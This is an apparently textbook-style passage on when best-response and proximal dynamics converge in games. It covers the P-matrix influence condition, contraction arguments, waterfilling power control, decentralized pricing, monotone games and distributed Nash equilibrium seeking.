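The influence condition, also called the $P_\Upsilon$ condition, requires $\Upsilon$ to be a P-matrix. This means that if we keep any group of players and delete the other rows and columns, the remaining matrix has a positive determinant. With two players, the condition requires positive curvatures and $\alpha_1\alpha_2 > \beta_{12}\beta_{21}$, so the product of the two reactions must be below 1. The pursuit game satisfies the condition exactly when $\mu > 1$. The investment game with a large and a small player fails it because the product is about 4 near the equilibrium.

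When every $\alpha_i$ is positive, the influence condition is equivalent to $\Gamma$ having a spectral radius below 1. Dividing each row of $\Upsilon$ by its $\alpha_i$ gives $I - \Gamma$ and doesn't change the sign of any of these determinants, so we can work with $I-\Gamma$. Let $m_S$ be its determinant for a group $S$ of players, with $m_S = 1$ for the empty group. Expanding a determinant gives

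$$\det\big((1+s)I - \Gamma\big) = \sum_S s^{\,N-|S|}\, m_S .$$

If every $m_S$ is positive, the sum is positive for every $s \ge 0$, so $\Gamma$ has no real eigenvalue of 1 or more. Since $\Gamma$ has no negative entries, its spectral radius is an eigenvalue by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and is therefore below 1.

Conversely, suppose the spectral radius is below 1. Deleting players can't raise it, so for any group $S$ the determinant of $I - t\,\Gamma_S$ is nonzero for all $t$ from 0 to 1. The determinant equals 1 at $t = 0$, so it is positive at $t = 1$.

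### Why the responses contract

Take two profiles $x$ and $y$, and let $b$ and $b'$ be player $i$'s best responses to them. Since $b$ minimises the player's cost when the others play $x_{-i}$, a small step from $b$ towards $b'$ can't lower that cost to first order. The same holds for a step from $b'$ towards $b$ when the others play $y_{-i}$. Writing $F_i$ for the slope of player $i$'s cost, these two facts are

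$$F_i(b, x_{-i})\cdot(b'-b) \ge 0, \qquad F_i(b', y_{-i})\cdot(b-b') \ge 0 .$$

Adding them gives

$$\big(F_i(b', y_{-i}) - F_i(b, x_{-i})\big)\cdot(b-b') \ge 0 .$$

The slope differs between the two points for two reasons. The player's own choice differs, which contributes at most $-\alpha_i\|b-b'\|^2$ to the left side. The rivals' choices also differ, which contributes at most $\sum_j \beta_{ij}\|x_j-y_j\|\,\|b-b'\|$. The sum can only be nonnegative if

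$$\|b-b'\| \le \sum_{j\ne i} \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\alpha_i}\,\|x_j - y_j\| .$$

So if $e$ lists the distance between the two profiles for each player, and $e'$ lists the distance between the best responses to them, then $e' \le \Gamma e$ in every entry. This still holds when the players' choices are constrained, for example when output can't be negative.

What remains is to choose a measure of distance that $\Gamma$ shrinks. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones and

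$$c = \mathbf 1 + \Gamma\mathbf 1 + \Gamma^2\mathbf 1 + \cdots .$$

The sum is finite because the spectral radius is below 1. Multiplying the sum by $\Gamma$ removes its first term, so $\Gamma c = c - \mathbf 1$, which is smaller than $c$ in every entry. Let $\delta < 1$ be the largest ratio between matching entries of $\Gamma c$ and $c$. If every $e_j$ is at most $m c_j$, then every $e_i'$ is at most $\delta m c_i$. The best-response map is therefore a contraction in the weighted maximum distance, $\max_i e_i/c_i$.

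As before, unequal weights are needed when a player overreacts. Scutari and colleagues give an example with costs $x^2/2 + 4xy$ and $y^2/2 - xy/8$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 10 and $y$ between −2 and 2. The first player moves up to four units for each unit the second moves, and the second moves at most an eighth of a unit for each unit the first moves. The spectral radius of $\Gamma$ is $\sqrt{4 \cdot 1/8} \approx 0.71$, so play converges. The first player's weight is $4\sqrt2 \approx 5.7$ times the second's.

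If the dynamics are a contraction, we can also calculate how many rounds are enough to get within a given distance of the equilibrium, without knowing where it is. If each round multiplies the distance by at most $q$ and the first move covers a distance $d$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $d\,q^n/(1-q)$. In the two-firm quantity game starting from zero, $d = 1$ and $q = 1/2$, so 11 rounds guarantee an error below 0.001, although 10 are actually enough.

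### Why the order of moves doesn't matter

Suppose each player $i$ is within $m c_i$ of its equilibrium choice. The profiles that satisfy this form a box. If player $i$ best-responds to any profile in the box, it lands within $\delta m c_i$ of its equilibrium choice, even if its information about rivals is many rounds old. Once everyone has moved and nobody is using information from before those moves, the whole profile is in a box smaller by the factor $\delta$. The same reasoning then applies to the smaller box, and so on.

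This argument needs a box because combining coordinates from points in a box always gives another point in the box. A ball does not have this property, so if each player combines its rivals' choices from different times, the result can lie outside a ball that contained every past profile. For example, the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the origin, but taking the first player's choice from the first profile and the second player's from the second gives (1, 1), at distance 1.41.

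Scutari and colleagues therefore need only two assumptions about timing, that every player keeps updating and that every player eventually stops using any given piece of old information. Simultaneous play, turn-taking and irregular play with delays are special cases. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the influence condition also makes best-response dynamics converge in continuous time.

Lei and colleagues use contraction to analyse games in which players can only estimate their best responses, because their costs are averages over random events. The expected error still shrinks geometrically if the players improve their estimates at a suitable rate. When $N$ players update simultaneously, the number of samples they need to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ grows like $N/\epsilon^2$, which matches what standard sampling methods achieve for a single optimisation problem. The bound is much worse with delays,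 growing slightly faster than $1/\epsilon^8$ if players are guaranteed to update only once every two rounds and may use information two rounds old.

In the quantity game, every off-diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ is 1/2, so the spectral radius is $(N-1)/2$, which is below 1 only for two firms. When firms respond simultaneously, this condition correctly identifies which markets converge, since three firms cycle and four or more diverge. But larger markets can converge when the firms take turns, as the four-firm market did. The influence condition can't hold for these markets, because it would guarantee that they also converge under simultaneous play, and they don't.

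### Radio links that share frequencies

Communication engineers have used this test to decide when transmitters can choose their own power levels. Suppose several transmitter-receiver pairs share a set of frequency bands. Transmitter $i$ divides a fixed power budget among the bands to maximise its data rate, treating the other transmitters' signals as noise.

The link's best response is called waterfilling. For each band, the link divides the noise plus interference at its receiver by the strength of its own channel. The results are like the heights of an uneven floor, and the power budget is like water poured on top. The depth of the water in each band is the power the link uses there. If the floor heights in two bands are 0.1 and 0.5 and the budget is 1, the water settles at a level of 0.8 and the powers are 0.7 and 0.3. If interference raises the first floor to 0.3, the level rises to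 0.9 and the powers become 0.6 and 0.4.

Although the data rate contains logarithms, waterfilling is also the best response in a game with a simpler, quadratic cost. Among all the ways to spend the full budget, it minimises half the squared length of the power vector plus the inner product of that vector with the floor heights. This cost has curvature 1, so we only need to measure the links' influences on one another. Each unit of power that link $j$ puts in band $k$ raises link $i$'s floor there by $|H_{ij}(k)|^2/|H_{ii}(k)|^2$, where $H_{ij}(k)$ describes the channel from transmitter $j$ to receiver $i$. The entry of $\Gamma$ for link $j$'s influence on link $i$ is the largest of these ratios over the bands.

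If the spectral radius is below 1, the game has one equilibrium, and the links reach it by repeated waterfilling. For instance, if every interfering channel is at most a tenth as strong as the direct one, the condition holds for up to ten links. The links don't need a common clock, and no link has to know which transmitters interfere at its receiver.

Strong interference can create several equilibria, in which case the condition must fail. Repeated waterfilling may not converge in such a network, so Scutari and colleagues also developed methods for games with more than one equilibrium.

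### Prices set product by product

Large sellers face a similar problem when a separate algorithm sets the price of each product. Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, study a game in which demand for product $i$ is $a_i + \sum_j b_{ij}p_j$ and each product's price maximises its own revenue. They require the absolute effects of the other prices on a product's demand to add up to at most a fraction $\mu < 1$ of the absolute effect of its own price, and they apply the same limit to the effects of its price on demand for the other products. The products may be substitutes or complements, and their effects on each other need not be equal.

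Since revenue is price times demand, its curvature in the product's own price is twice the own-price effect. Each row of $\Gamma$ therefore sums to at most $\mu/2$, and simultaneous best responses at least halve the largest price error every round. Chen and colleagues cite convergence results for gradient-based and no-regret learning, in which each algorithm adjusts its price using only its own product's results.

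They mainly study how much revenue the firm loses by not coordinating its prices. At equilibrium, the firm earns at least a fraction $4(1-\mu)/(2-\mu)^2$ of the best possible revenue, and in some markets it earns exactly that fraction. The fraction is 89% when $\mu = 0.5$ but only 33% when $\mu = 0.9$. Even when $\mu = 0.9$, each round of best responses shrinks the largest distance between a price and its equilibrium value by at least 55%. Prices can therefore settle quickly near an equilibrium where the firm earns about a third of what it would with coordinated prices.

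### Why the proximal weight cancels

A proximal penalty adds $1/\tau$ to each player's curvature, so we might expect it to make the condition easier to satisfy. But the penalty also ties the response to the player's own last choice, and this is a new influence of size $1/\tau$. The matrix that Lei and colleagues take from Facchinei and Pang's work on simultaneous proximal responses includes both effects. Call it $\Gamma_\tau$. In terms of $\tau$ its entries are

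$$\frac{1}{1+\tau\alpha_i} \text{ on the diagonal}, \qquad \frac{\tau\beta_{ij}}{1+\tau\alpha_i} \text{ elsewhere}.$$

Subtracting this matrix from the identity gives

$$I - \Gamma_\tau = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{\tau}{1+\tau\alpha_1} & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & \frac{\tau}{1+\tau\alpha_N} \end{pmatrix} \Upsilon .$$

The first matrix on the right only multiplies each row of $\Upsilon$ by a positive number, so $I-\Gamma_\tau$ is a P-matrix exactly when $\Upsilon$ is. By the earlier equivalence, the spectral radius of $\Gamma_\tau$ is below 1 for every $\tau$ or for none. A game therefore passes the proximal test only if it passes the test for plain best responses.

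When a game meets the condition, the proximal penalty slows the guaranteed convergence. In the two-firm quantity game, the spectral radius rises from 0.5 for plain best responses to 0.75 for proximal responses with $\tau = 1$.

Caution nevertheless makes the four-firm market converge when $\tau$ is below 4. The test can't show this because $\Upsilon$ records only the sizes of the influences. In another market with the same $\Upsilon$, each firm expands by half of its rivals' total expansion. If all four firms start one unit above a resting point, their best responses are 1.5 units above it. Any partial step towards those responses moves the firms further from the resting point, so no amount of caution helps. A test based on $\Upsilon$ alone must give the same result for both markets.

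The weight doesn't cancel if players keep their anchors fixed while they respond to one another, as they do when computing a joint proximal step. Each player's own past choice is then a constant, so it doesn't count as an influence. Scutari and colleagues show that the matrix for this inner process is $\Upsilon + \tfrac1\tau I$, which is a P-matrix for small enough $\tau$, so the inner process converges. Any $\tau$ is small enough if $1/\tau$ exceeds $\sum_j\beta_{ij} - \alpha_i$ for every player $i$, which in the four-firm market means $\tau < 2$. For the sequence of joint steps to reach an equilibrium, they also require the game to be monotone.

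### Influence on a network

In many games a player responds only to its neighbours. Parise and Ozdaglar represent this influence with a matrix $G$, where $G_{ij}$ is the weight player $i$ gives to player $j$. Each player's cost depends on its own choice and the weighted total of its neighbours' choices. Let $\kappa_1$ be the smallest curvature of any player's cost in its own choice, and let $\kappa_2$ be the most that a unit change in the weighted total can change the slope of any player's cost in its own choice.

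The influence condition holds if $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$ times either the largest row sum of $G$ or the spectral norm of $G$ is below 1. A row sum is the total weight that a player gives to its neighbours, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch a vector. Both tests are easier to apply than the full condition, and they can give quite different answers.

The table shows how large $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$ may be in networks of ten players with links of weight 1. The last column assumes that all players have the same curvature and react equally strongly.

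| Network | Row-sum test | Spectral-norm test | Influence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone affects everyone) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Star, with influence in both directions | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Star, where only the centre affects others | 1 | 0.33 | no limit |
| Ring, where both neighbours matter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the star where only the centre affects others, the centre settles after one move because nobody affects it. The other players settle when they next respond to it, however strongly they react. The spectral radius of $\Gamma$ is 0 because no player's move feeds back to that player, but neither of the simpler tests detects this convergence.

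For symmetric networks, the spectral-norm test is never stricter than the row-sum test. The row-sum test is more useful when influence runs mostly one way. In Parise and Ozdaglar's example network with one dominant trend setter, the row-sum test allows a ratio up to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the spectral-norm test.

Adding players makes the condition harder to satisfy only if it increases the total influence on each player. In a complete network of $N$ players the ratio must be below $1/(N-1)$, so with 101 players, each player's reaction to a change by any one other player must be less than 1% of that change. In a ring the limit stays at one half however many players join, because each player still has only two neighbors.

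### Games that converge without passing

Because $\Upsilon$ leaves out the signs of the influences, the condition rejects games in which reactions partly cancel. Take four players whose best responses are

$$x_1 = \tfrac12(x_2+x_3+x_4), \quad x_2 = \tfrac12(-x_1+x_3-x_4), \quad x_3 = \tfrac12(-x_1-x_2+x_4), \quad x_4 = \tfrac12(-x_1+x_2-x_3).$$

In every pair of players, one moves with the other while the other moves against it, as in the pursuit game. The matrix $\Gamma$ is the same as in the four-firm market, so its spectral radius is again 1.5. But when all four players respond at once, play goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and then to (−0.75, 0, 0, 0). Every two rounds multiply the whole profile by −3/4, so play converges from any starting point.

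This convergence depends on timing, however. Chazan and Miranker proved in 1969 that when responses are linear and choices are unlimited, play converges under every schedule of delayed updates only if the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute reactions is below 1. For such games, the influence condition is therefore no stricter than necessary to guarantee convergence under all schedules. A weaker condition may be enough if we know how the players will take turns.

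The condition can also be too strict because it uses the strongest reaction anywhere in the game. Parise and Ozdaglar model a race between two players who choose efforts between 1 and 5. The best response to a rival's effort $z$ is $1 + \gamma z(5-z)$, or 5 if that is smaller, so players work harder as the rival does until they become discouraged and reduce their effort. The steepest reaction is $5\gamma$, so the condition guarantees convergence only for $\gamma$ below 0.2, although the equilibrium is unique for $\gamma$ up to about 0.487.

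Simultaneous play converges throughout that larger range. A two-step cycle in one player's efforts would give a second, asymmetric equilibrium, so no such cycle can exist where the equilibrium is unique. Coppel proved in 1955 that repeated responses on an interval converge if there are no two-step cycles. At $\gamma = 0.3$, for example, the steepest reaction is 1.5, but the reaction at the equilibrium is about −0.2.

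Another limitation is that every player's cost must be curved in that player's own action at every profile. The condition fails if $\alpha_i$ is zero for even one player at one profile, so it excludes the game with costs $xy$ and $-xy$.

For games played on whole numbers, a reaction size of 1 is close to the true boundary between play that diverges and play that settles into a cycle. Sankaranarayanan's theorem shows that strong influence makes play diverge, and a counterpart shows that if every measure of influence is below 1, play always ends in a cycle among finitely many profiles, though the cycle need not be an equilibrium. In the pursuit game with $\mu = 1.2$, each reaction is 0.83 of the rival's choice, rounded to the nearest whole number. Play from any start comes within 3 of the equilibrium, but because 0.83 rounds to 1, play from (1, 0) goes through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), returns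 to (1, 0), and repeats forever.

Neither theorem applies if some measures are above 1 and others below, as in Scutari and colleagues' game with reactions of 4 and 1/8. If that game's players could choose any whole numbers, play would still stay bounded, because the product of the two reactions is 1/2.

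## What does monotonicity guarantee, and which methods converge under it?

The influence condition ignores whether a rival's move pushes a player up or down. The four-firm market and the pursuit game with $\mu$ below 1 therefore fail it, although both have a unique equilibrium. Monotonicity accounts for direction, so opposite influences can cancel. It guarantees a unique equilibrium in many games with strong influence. Best responses can still cycle in these games, but several methods that update more carefully converge.

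### Rosen's condition

A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, and J. B. Rosen wanted a similar guarantee for games. It isn't enough for each player's cost to be strictly convex in its own choice. In the two-firm market with tripled reactions, every cost has curvature 1, yet there are three equilibria. In 1965 Rosen found a condition on all the players' slopes together. He worked with payoffs and named it diagonal strict concavity. For costs, it requires positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ such that

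$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(F_i(x) - F_i(y)\big)\cdot(x_i - y_i) > 0 \quad\text{for all } x \ne y .$$

If all the weights are 1, this is strict monotonicity.

To prove uniqueness, suppose $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria. At $x$, player $i$ can't gain by moving towards $y_i$, so $F_i(x)\cdot(y_i - x_i) \ge 0$. At $y$, it can't gain by moving towards $x_i$, so $F_i(y)\cdot(x_i-y_i) \ge 0$. Adding the two gives $(F_i(x)-F_i(y))\cdot(x_i-y_i) \le 0$ for every player, so no sum of these terms with positive weights can be positive. Rosen also proved that an equilibrium exists if the costs are continuous and convex in each player's own choice, and the choice sets are closed, bounded and convex.

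The weights are there because multiplying a player's cost by a positive number changes neither its best responses nor the equilibria. A test for uniqueness shouldn't depend on such a change of units. Take the game with costs $x^2/2 + 4xy$ and $y^2/2 - xy/8$, which Scutari and colleagues use to show that a game can satisfy the influence condition without being monotone. If two profiles differ by $(1, -1)$, the sum with equal weights is $1 - 4 + 1 + \tfrac18 = -1.875$. If the second player's weight is 32, the sum for a difference of $(a, b)$ is

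$$(a + 4b)\,a + 32\,(b - \tfrac18 a)\,b = a^2 + 32\,b^2,$$

which is always positive.

Suitable weights exist whenever the influence condition holds. In a proof about continuous-time play, Parise and Ozdaglar use the theorem that if $\Upsilon$ is a P-matrix, some positive row weights $w_i$ make $\sum_i w_i e_i (\Upsilon e)_i$ positive for every nonzero $e$. If $e_i$ is the distance between $x_i$ and $y_i$, this sum is at most the sum in Rosen's condition. So every game that satisfies the influence condition also satisfies Rosen's, but the four-firm market satisfies only Rosen's.

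Rosen also allowed players to share a constraint, such as a limit on their total output. The game can then have many equilibria, and under his condition each set of weights determines one of them.

### Monotone, strictly monotone and strongly monotone games

We can check monotonicity with derivatives instead of comparing every pair of profiles. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which player $i$'s slope changes as player $j$ moves. A small change $v$ in the profile changes $F$ by approximately $Jv$, and monotonicity requires $v\cdot Jv \ge 0$ for every $v$ at every profile. Replacing $J$ by its transpose doesn't change $v\cdot Jv$, so only the symmetric part $S = (J + J^\top)/2$ matters. The entry of $S$ for two players is the average of their influences on each other's slopes.

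Scutari and colleagues list what each degree of monotonicity implies for equilibria.

| Game gradient $F$ | Test on the eigenvalues of $S$ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | None is negative at any profile | A convex set, possibly empty |
| Strictly monotone | All are positive at every profile (sufficient, not necessary) | At most one |
| Strongly monotone with constant $\mu$ | All are at least $\mu > 0$ at every profile | Exactly one |

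$F$ can be strictly monotone without passing the strict test. For example, a single player with cost $x^4/4$ has $F(x) = x^3$, which is strictly monotone although its derivative is zero at 0.

In the pursuit game, the two influences, 1 and −1, average to zero, so $S$ is $\mu$ times the identity and the game is strongly monotone however large the interaction is relative to $\mu$. In the quantity game, $J$ is already symmetric, with eigenvalues $1/2$ and $(N+1)/2$, so the strong monotonicity constant is $1/2$ for any number of firms. When firm 1's coefficient changes from $1/2$ to $-3/2$, its average with the rivals' $1/2$ becomes $-1/2$. This only reverses the sign of firm 1's off-diagonal entries in $S$, so the eigenvalues stay the same. The two-firm market with tripled reactions has eigenvalues $5/2$ and $-1/2$, so it isn't monotone.

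The effect of adding players depends on the network. Suppose links run both ways, all players react equally strongly, and each cuts back when its neighbours expand. Parise and Ozdaglar show that the game is strongly monotone if $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$, the strength of the players' reactions relative to their own curvature, is below $1/|\lambda_{\min}(G)|$, where $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network matrix. In a complete network of ten players, this limit is 1, compared with 0.11 for the influence condition, and it stays at 1 however many players join. In a ring of ten, both conditions give 0.5. Players around the ring can alternate between erring upwards and erring downwards, so that each player's neighbours reinforce its error, whereas no pattern of errors can do this for every player in a complete network.

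A monotone game may have no equilibrium if the players' choices are unbounded. A player with cost $x$ can always do better by choosing a lower $x$, even though $F$ is constant and therefore monotone. The cost $e^x$ has no minimum either, although its $F$ is strictly monotone. A monotone game may also have infinitely many equilibria, as in the three-player ring game with costs $x_i(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1})$, where the equilibria are all the profiles in which the three choices are equal.

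The set of equilibria is convex because, in a monotone game with continuous $F$, a profile $x^*$ is an equilibrium exactly when

$$F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every allowed profile } x .$$

Adding the monotonicity inequality to the equilibrium condition $F(x^*)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge 0$ gives $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge 0$ for every feasible $x$, and the converse follows from continuity. For each fixed $x$, the second inequality is linear in $x^*$, so the equilibria are the feasible points that lie in all of the corresponding half-spaces. It also implies that, to first order, a small step against $F$ never increases the distance to an equilibrium. Most of the convergence proofs below rely on this property.

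Strong monotonicity guarantees existence because, far from any given profile $x_0$, the slopes push play back towards it. Comparing $x$ with $x_0$ gives

$$F(x)\cdot(x-x_0) \ge \mu\|x-x_0\|^2 - \|F(x_0)\|\,\|x-x_0\| ,$$

which is positive once $x$ is farther than $\|F(x_0)\|/\mu$ from $x_0$. If we add an artificial limit on how far play can go beyond that distance, the limited game has an equilibrium. It can't be at the artificial limit, so it is also an equilibrium of the original game. In the four-firm market, starting from zero output, the bound places the equilibrium within a distance of 4. The actual distance is 0.8.

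### Why best responses can still overshoot

Strong monotonicity doesn't make best responses converge, as the four-firm market shows. Parise and Ozdaglar explain why for costs of the form $\tfrac12\|x_i\|^2 + f_i(x_{-i})\cdot x_i$. Here $F_i(x) = x_i + f_i(x_{-i})$, and the best response is

$$B_i(x) = \Pi\big(x_i - F_i(x)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ replaces a point by the nearest allowed one. So the player takes a projected gradient step of length exactly 1. If its own curvature is $\kappa$ instead of 1, the length is $1/\kappa$. In the pursuit game this is $1/\mu$, so a player with a weak own cost takes a long step.

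Shorter steps do converge. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $F$, the most that $F$ can change per unit of change in the profile, and let $\nu$ be the step length. Suppose two copies of the game start at $x$ and $y$ and take one step each. Projection never moves two points further apart, so the squared distance between the new profiles is at most

$$\|x-y\|^2 - 2\nu\,(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y) + \nu^2\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2 \;\le\; (1 - 2\nu\mu + \nu^2L^2)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

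The factor on the right is below 1 when $\nu < 2\mu/L^2$. It is smallest at $\nu = \mu/L^2$, where it equals $1 - \mu^2/L^2$.

In the pursuit game $L^2 = 1+\mu^2$, and the bound is exact. Steps of length $\nu$ converge if and only if $\nu < 2\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, and the best-response length $1/\mu$ is below this limit exactly when $\mu > 1$. In the four-firm market, $F$ multiplies by 2.5 any error that all firms share, so steps converge when they are shorter than $2/2.5 = 0.8$. Partial adjustment has the same limit, because a partial best response is a shorter gradient step in that market.

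The bound can be much too strict in less simple games. In the market where firm 1 expands when its rivals do, $L^2$ is about 10.8, so the proof guarantees convergence only for steps below 0.09. But near the equilibrium, the method converges with any step below about 0.71.

Sonin and colleagues apply the method to their investment game, which they show is strongly monotone with a constant of at least the smallest value of $a_ib_i/(b_i+R)^3$ over the projects, where $R$ is the players' total budget. If every player moves its money in the direction of its marginal returns, play therefore converges when the steps are short enough. In the example where best responses cycled, with a player of budget 70 and another of budget 1, their constant is about 0.00001 and $L$ is at least 8, so the general bound allows steps only up to about $3\times10^{-7}$. With steps that short, the large player would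 need billions of rounds to move the 6 units from one end of the cycle to its equilibrium choice. Near the equilibrium, play would converge even with steps of length 100. The bound is so low because it also has to cover profiles where one project is almost empty and a little extra money sharply changes its marginal return.

Gradient steps converge more slowly in games than in the minimisation of a single function. If $L/\mu = 100$, halving the error with the best step length takes about 13,900 gradient steps in the pursuit game, but at most 35 when minimising a function whose curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$.

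Scutari and colleagues also object that selfish users could do better by ignoring the prescribed step, so some authority would have to impose the method. A best response is at least in the player's immediate interest.

### Best responses in continuous time

In continuous time players don't jump, so the fixed step length stops being a problem. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that $\dot x = B(x) - x$ converges to the equilibrium from every start if the game is strongly monotone and each player's own cost is quadratic with a fixed curvature. Their proof follows the quantity

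$$V(x) = F(x)\cdot(x - B(x)) - \tfrac12\|x-B(x)\|^2 ,$$

written here for curvature 1. For these costs, $V$ is the total amount that the players could save if each best-responded while the others stayed put. It is zero only at the equilibrium.

Write $d = B(x) - x$ for the direction in which play moves. Because each $B_i$ is already the best choice, a small change in it has no first-order effect on $V$ that raises the savings. We therefore only need to count how $V$ changes with $x$, which gives

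$$\dot V = \big(F(x)\cdot d + \|d\|^2\big) - d\cdot J(x)\,d .$$

The first-order condition for a best response makes the bracket at most zero, and strong monotonicity makes $d \cdot Jd$ at least $\mu\|d\|^2$. Therefore $\dot V \le -\mu\|d\|^2$, so the possible savings keep falling until no player wants to move.

In the four-firm market, each firm can save 0.5 when all outputs start at zero, so $V$ is 2. In continuous time, the outputs rise smoothly towards 0.4. If the firms instead jump to their best responses, each produces 1 and could then save 1 by shutting down, so $V$ rises to 4.

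In the pursuit game, continuous best responses shrink the distance from equilibrium at the same rate for every $\mu > 0$, but rotate faster as $\mu$ gets smaller. If players move a fraction $h$ of the way to their best responses in each round, they converge only if $h$ is below $2\mu^2/(1+\mu^2)$, which is 0.4 for $\mu = 1/2$ but only about 0.02 for $\mu = 0.1$.

### Games that are only monotone

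If $\mu$ is zero, the gradient bound no longer allows any step. A better proof couldn't fix this, because in the pursuit game without own costs, simultaneous gradient steps of any length move play away from the equilibrium. Joint proximal steps still converge to an equilibrium, for every $\tau > 0$ and from every start, if $F$ is monotone and continuous, the choice sets are closed and convex, and the game has an equilibrium. Martinet introduced the method in 1970, and Rockafellar proved a general version of this result in 1976.

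Let $x^+$ be the profile after a joint step from $x$. Since $x^+$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game,

$$\Big(F(x^+) + \tfrac1\tau(x^+ - x)\Big)\cdot(z - x^+) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every allowed } z .$$

Take $z$ to be an equilibrium $x^*$ of the original game. Monotonicity gives $F(x^+)\cdot(x^+ - x^*) \ge 0$, so what remains is $(x - x^+)\cdot(x^+ - x^*) \ge 0$. This means that the angle at $x^+$ between the directions to $x$ and to $x^*$ is at least a right angle, and therefore

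$$\|x^+ - x^*\|^2 \le \|x - x^*\|^2 - \|x^+ - x\|^2 .$$

Each step brings play closer to every equilibrium, by an amount that depends on the step's length. The squared step lengths sum to at most the squared starting distance $D^2$, so the steps shrink to zero. Since play stays in a bounded region, a subsequence of profiles converges. The penalty vanishes at its limit, so the limit is an equilibrium. The distance to that equilibrium never increases, so the whole sequence converges to it.

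The shrinking distance to equilibrium plays the role that the falling cost has for a player who acts alone.

The same argument also bounds the convergence rate. A joint step never moves two profiles further apart, so no step is longer than the one before it, and the $k$-th step is at most $D/\sqrt k$ long. After that step, no player can lower its cost by more than $D/(\tau\sqrt k)$ per unit of distance it moves. In a strongly monotone game, convergence is geometric because each step multiplies the error by at most $1/(1+\tau\mu)$.

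When a game has several equilibria, the one that play reaches depends on the starting point. In the three-player ring, joint steps never change the average choice, so play ends with all three players at the average of their starting choices. Scutari and colleagues show how a designer can choose the equilibrium. The designer picks a convex function $\varphi$ that is low at desirable profiles, and every player adds $\varepsilon_n\varphi$ to its cost in round $n$. The weights $\varepsilon_n$ must shrink to zero, so that the added term doesn't distort the equilibrium, but their sum must be infinite, as with $\varepsilon_n = 1/(n+1)$. If the sum were finite, the added term might not move play all the way to the best equilibrium. Under mild conditions on $\varphi$, and with a large enough proximal penalty, play then approaches the equilibria with the lowest $\varphi$.

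### Computing the joint step

Every joint step requires solving a game, which Scutari and colleagues do with a double loop. In the inner loop, the players best-respond with their anchors fixed. This loop converges for small enough $\tau$, even if the players don't synchronise their responses. In the outer loop, they move the anchors.

The inner solutions can be inexact as long as the errors have a finite sum over all rounds. Each player can check its own accuracy by calculating how far one gradient step in the penalised game would move it. When that distance is small enough, the player sends one bit to the others, and the anchors move once everyone has done so. Scutari and colleagues also suggest a version without signals, in which a player moves its anchor when its own accuracy measure stops changing. This version worked well in their radio simulations, but they have no proof that it converges.

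The pursuit game without own costs shows how accurate the inner loop needs to be. The table gives the factor by which the distance from equilibrium changes when $\tau = 1/2$ and the players stop after a fixed number of simultaneous responses.

| Responses before the anchors move | Factor per anchor move | Average factor per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.943 |
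| 4 | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| Unlimited (exact joint step) | 0.894 | |

In this game, using one response per step is the same as separate proximal play, which spirals outward. Using two responses per step converges almost as fast as taking exact joint steps, and computing the steps more accurately is mostly wasted effort.

Preconditioning avoids the inner loop. It replaces the ordinary penalty, which treats movement in all directions alike, with one that depends on a symmetric matrix $\Phi$. When choices are unconstrained, the new profile then satisfies $F(x^+) + \Phi\,(x^+ - x) = 0$. If $\Phi$ is positive definite, the convergence proof still holds, with distances measured in the norm $\Phi$ defines. Within that condition, we have some freedom to choose a $\Phi$ that cancels the terms linking the players' new choices.

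In the pursuit game without own costs, take

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1/\tau & -1 \\ -1 & 1/\tau \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first player's equation is $y^+ + (x^+ - x)/\tau - (y^+ - y) = 0$. The new choice $y^+$ cancels, leaving $x^+ = x - \tau y$, which the first player can compute alone. The second player's equation then gives $y^+ = y + \tau(2x^+ - x)$, so the second player moves next and responds to where the first would be if it repeated its last move. The matrix is positive definite when $\tau < 1$, and each round then multiplies the error by $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ in the long run. If the second player responds to $x^+$ itself, as in ordinary turn-taking, play circles forever. Chambolle and Pock popularised this method for image processing in 2011, and He and Yuan soon showed that it is a proximal-point method.

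*A fully-distributed proximal-point algorithm for Nash equilibrium seeking with linear convergence rate* (Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico, 2019) uses preconditioning for games in which players can see only their neighbours in a communication network, although their costs may depend on everyone. Each player keeps an estimate of every other player's choice. To make the estimates agree, the method adds a term for disagreement between neighbours to the equilibrium condition, but this makes each player's new estimates depend on its neighbours' new estimates. The preconditioning matrix $\Phi = I + W$, where $W$ holds the weights with which players average their neighbours' values, cancels the terms that create this dependence.

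In each round, a player moves its estimates of the others halfway towards the neighbourhood average. It then makes a proximal response to the new estimates, with penalties for moving away from its own last choice and from its neighbours' average estimate of that choice. The players communicate once per round. Acting on estimates usually destroys monotonicity, because the estimates can disagree. But for small enough steps, the monotonicity inequality still holds between any profile and the equilibrium, which is enough for the proof. Bianchi and colleagues prove geometric convergence when the original game is strongly monotone and $F$ is Lipschitz.

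*Fast generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information* (Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico, 2020) extends the method to players who share constraints. Players can compute their responses inexactly, and the limits on the step sizes don't shrink to zero as more players join. In the paper's simulations, the method took fewer rounds than gradient methods and less computation in total, although each player solves an optimisation problem in every round.

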